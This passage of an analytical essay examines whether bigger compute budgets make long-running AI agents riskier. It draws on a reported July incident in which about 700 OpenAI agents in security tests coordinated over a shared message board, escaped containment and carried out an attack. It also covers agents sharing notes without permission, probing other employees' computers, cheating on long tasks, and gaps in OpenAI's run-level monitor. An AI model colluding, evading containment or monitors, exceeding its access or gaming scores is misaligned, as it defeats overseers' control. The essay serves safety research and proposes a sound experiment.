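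Neither incident isolates the effect of budget size. The earlier models that gave up on the GitHub post were trained differently from the new model, and the Hugging Face agents were numerous, poorly contained and often stuck. Outsiders also can't work out how much computation each agent used, since METR says only that the records were extremely long and that OpenAI redacted some of the numbers.

### Does a bigger budget mean a longer plan?

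A long job may consist of many short runs. An agent that runs a 20-second check every ten minutes can work for months without any run being long enough for an elaborate plan. If each run starts with no memory of earlier ones, it is about as limited as a single translation task. Drexler relied on this kind of separation and recommended systems that keep no memory between problems.

Stored notes weaken the protection. Summaries passed between short stages helped Wu and colleagues' small model solve more problems. The July agents did something similar without permission. The agent that set up their main message board shared its findings with a later agent that had the same test, which then became a leading organiser. So there is good evidence that notes can let separate runs continue a single effort, including one that nobody approved.

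Money spent on parallel copies doesn't necessarily lengthen a plan either. Sixteen agents working for an hour cost about as much as one agent working for sixteen hours, but none of the sixteen has more than an hour. This is a good reason not to treat a company's total spending as a measure of risk, unless the copies can delegate. METR estimates that the leading organiser in July sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that could have come from the organiser, directly or through other agents.

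Drexler expected collusion between AI systems to be fragile. He was writing about systems that answer questions, not agents in a security test, but his list of conditions that make collusion difficult is still useful for examining the July incident.

| Condition that makes collusion difficult | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| The plan needs a large number of participants | About 700 agents took part, but a few could make progress alone |
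| One defector can ruin the plan | At least one agent refused, and the attack continued |
| Participants have different histories and opposing aims | One internal model did most of the work, and many copies had the same problem |
| Each participant makes one decision that others can't see | Agents worked for days and could read each other's messages |
| Participants don't know much about their shared situation | The message board told them |

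The refusal appears in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post of the *Brief independent investigation*, which quotes the agent's reasoning that the plan was malicious. The incident supports Drexler's list of conditions, since few of them held once the agents could communicate. It also shows that developers can lose those conditions by accident. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents, but one shared service connected them.

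Work on a closely specified task still ends, even with a large budget. An AI system working on one of Epoch AI's Erdős problems stops when the proof assistant accepts its proof or when its time or money runs out. The July incident partly supports this objection, because activity on the message board fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended at about the same time.

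A specified end limits how long an agent works, but not what it does before then. The July tests were about as closely specified as tasks get. Shorter runs might not have prevented the attack either. It began more than two days after the first message on the board, and OpenAI had started more agents in the meantime. If every run had ended after a day, the newer agents could still have read what the earlier ones had learned.

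An agent that can ask for more budget may have a reason to get it, since an extension raises its chance of success. If its forecast influences whether the extension is granted, training could teach it to make overly optimistic forecasts. This is plausible, but the 2026 incidents don't test it, because those agents sought outside access and passing scores, not larger budgets. Agents also underestimate their token use when they have nothing obvious to gain from it, so a low estimate isn't evidence of a strategy.

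Letting agents request more time or report that a task is impossible could make them safer, because a stuck agent would then have an alternative to breaking the rules. The benefit is larger if a person rather than a program answers the request.

### What OpenAI changed, and the cost in delay

OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model after the first set of incidents. It used those incidents to write new tests, since its old tests had covered shorter work. It also trained the model to remember instructions and to avoid taking unwanted actions without permission, and gave users better ways to inspect a run.

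The biggest change was in monitoring. OpenAI's previous controls mostly judged one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would approve. The new monitor reads the whole run as it develops. If it finds signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, it can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested these safeguards by repeating some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored computers it had no good reason to use, and tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards around these same incidents, and it doesn't report how many situations it repeated or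 what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught.

OpenAI restored limited access some weeks before it described the pause on 20 July, but it doesn't say how long the pause lasted. Users also lost time afterwards, because OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious, and it interrupted work unnecessarily. If the monitor wrongly pauses a 40-minute job and the engineer doesn't notice for an hour, the job takes two and a half times as long. OpenAI has since tried to reduce these interruptions without weakening the safeguards.

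None of these four changes limits the size of a budget. OpenAI chose to keep long runs and watch them more closely, which makes sense if the model is useful because its runs are long. But safety then depends on the monitor working every time it's needed, and on OpenAI using it. The July tests ran without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products, and OpenAI claims those safeguards would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

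A short pause before the break-in also failed to prevent it. After agents overloaded an internal service in early July, OpenAI took the service offline, removed the access the agents had used and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the security tests on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day. The pause lasted about two days, but incident responders hadn't yet understood that the agents were communicating.

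OpenAI noticed the new activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and shut down its training service the next day. Its longer-term plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response.

Checking long runs after the fact is also slow and expensive. METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, or about $300 for each of the 1,300 or so records in its main set, although some of the credits went to experiments. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and warns that the agents were often unreliable.

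### An experiment that would isolate the budget

Researchers could test the effect of budgets by giving the same model the same tasks in the same secure environment and changing only the budget. They would count unsanctioned actions, such as breaking an instruction, using somebody else's access or tampering with the scoring. Some tasks should be impossible, since those seem to lead to the most unsanctioned actions.

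A simple count wouldn't be enough, because an agent that does more has more opportunities to misbehave. Suppose an agent takes an unsanctioned action on average once per 100 million tokens, at a constant rate. The chance of at least one such action in *B* million tokens is

1 − e^(−*B*/100)

This gives a 1% chance of at least one unsanctioned action in a run of one million tokens, about 10% in a run of 10 million and 63% in a run of 100 million. A hundred separate runs of one million tokens would together also have a 63% chance, so length itself adds risk only if the rate per token rises as the run continues.

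Three versions of the same test would separate these effects, with the same total budget in each.

| Version | Runs | Limit per run | Shared notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long run | 1 | 100 million tokens | Not needed |
| Separate short runs | 100 | 1 million tokens | No |
| Connected short runs | 100 | 1 million tokens | Yes |

If the long run produces more unsanctioned actions than the separate short runs, longer runs are riskier for the same amount of computation. If the connected runs behave like the long one, stored notes can undo the protection that short runs provide. Researchers could add versions in which agents pay for each token they use or can ask for a larger budget.

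If every run used its full budget, one set of all three versions would cost about $190 at Opus 5.5's prices, under the same assumptions as the 200-pass run. A hundred sets would cost about $19,000, far less than METR's investigation, though a secure environment and careful reading of the results would add to the total.

Some existing results come close. OpenAI compared how well its models remembered instructions in longer runs, but it published no figures by length. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary of a METR report, says that agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. That figure concerns task length rather than budget, and because longer tasks are also harder, it can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

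The UK AI Security Institute has already run the same models on the same tasks with different token limits to measure how often they succeeded. Counting the unsanctioned actions in those records would give a first estimate of how the number of such actions varies with the token limit, without the expense of running new agents. However, the institute's test environments would have limited which actions the agents could attempt.
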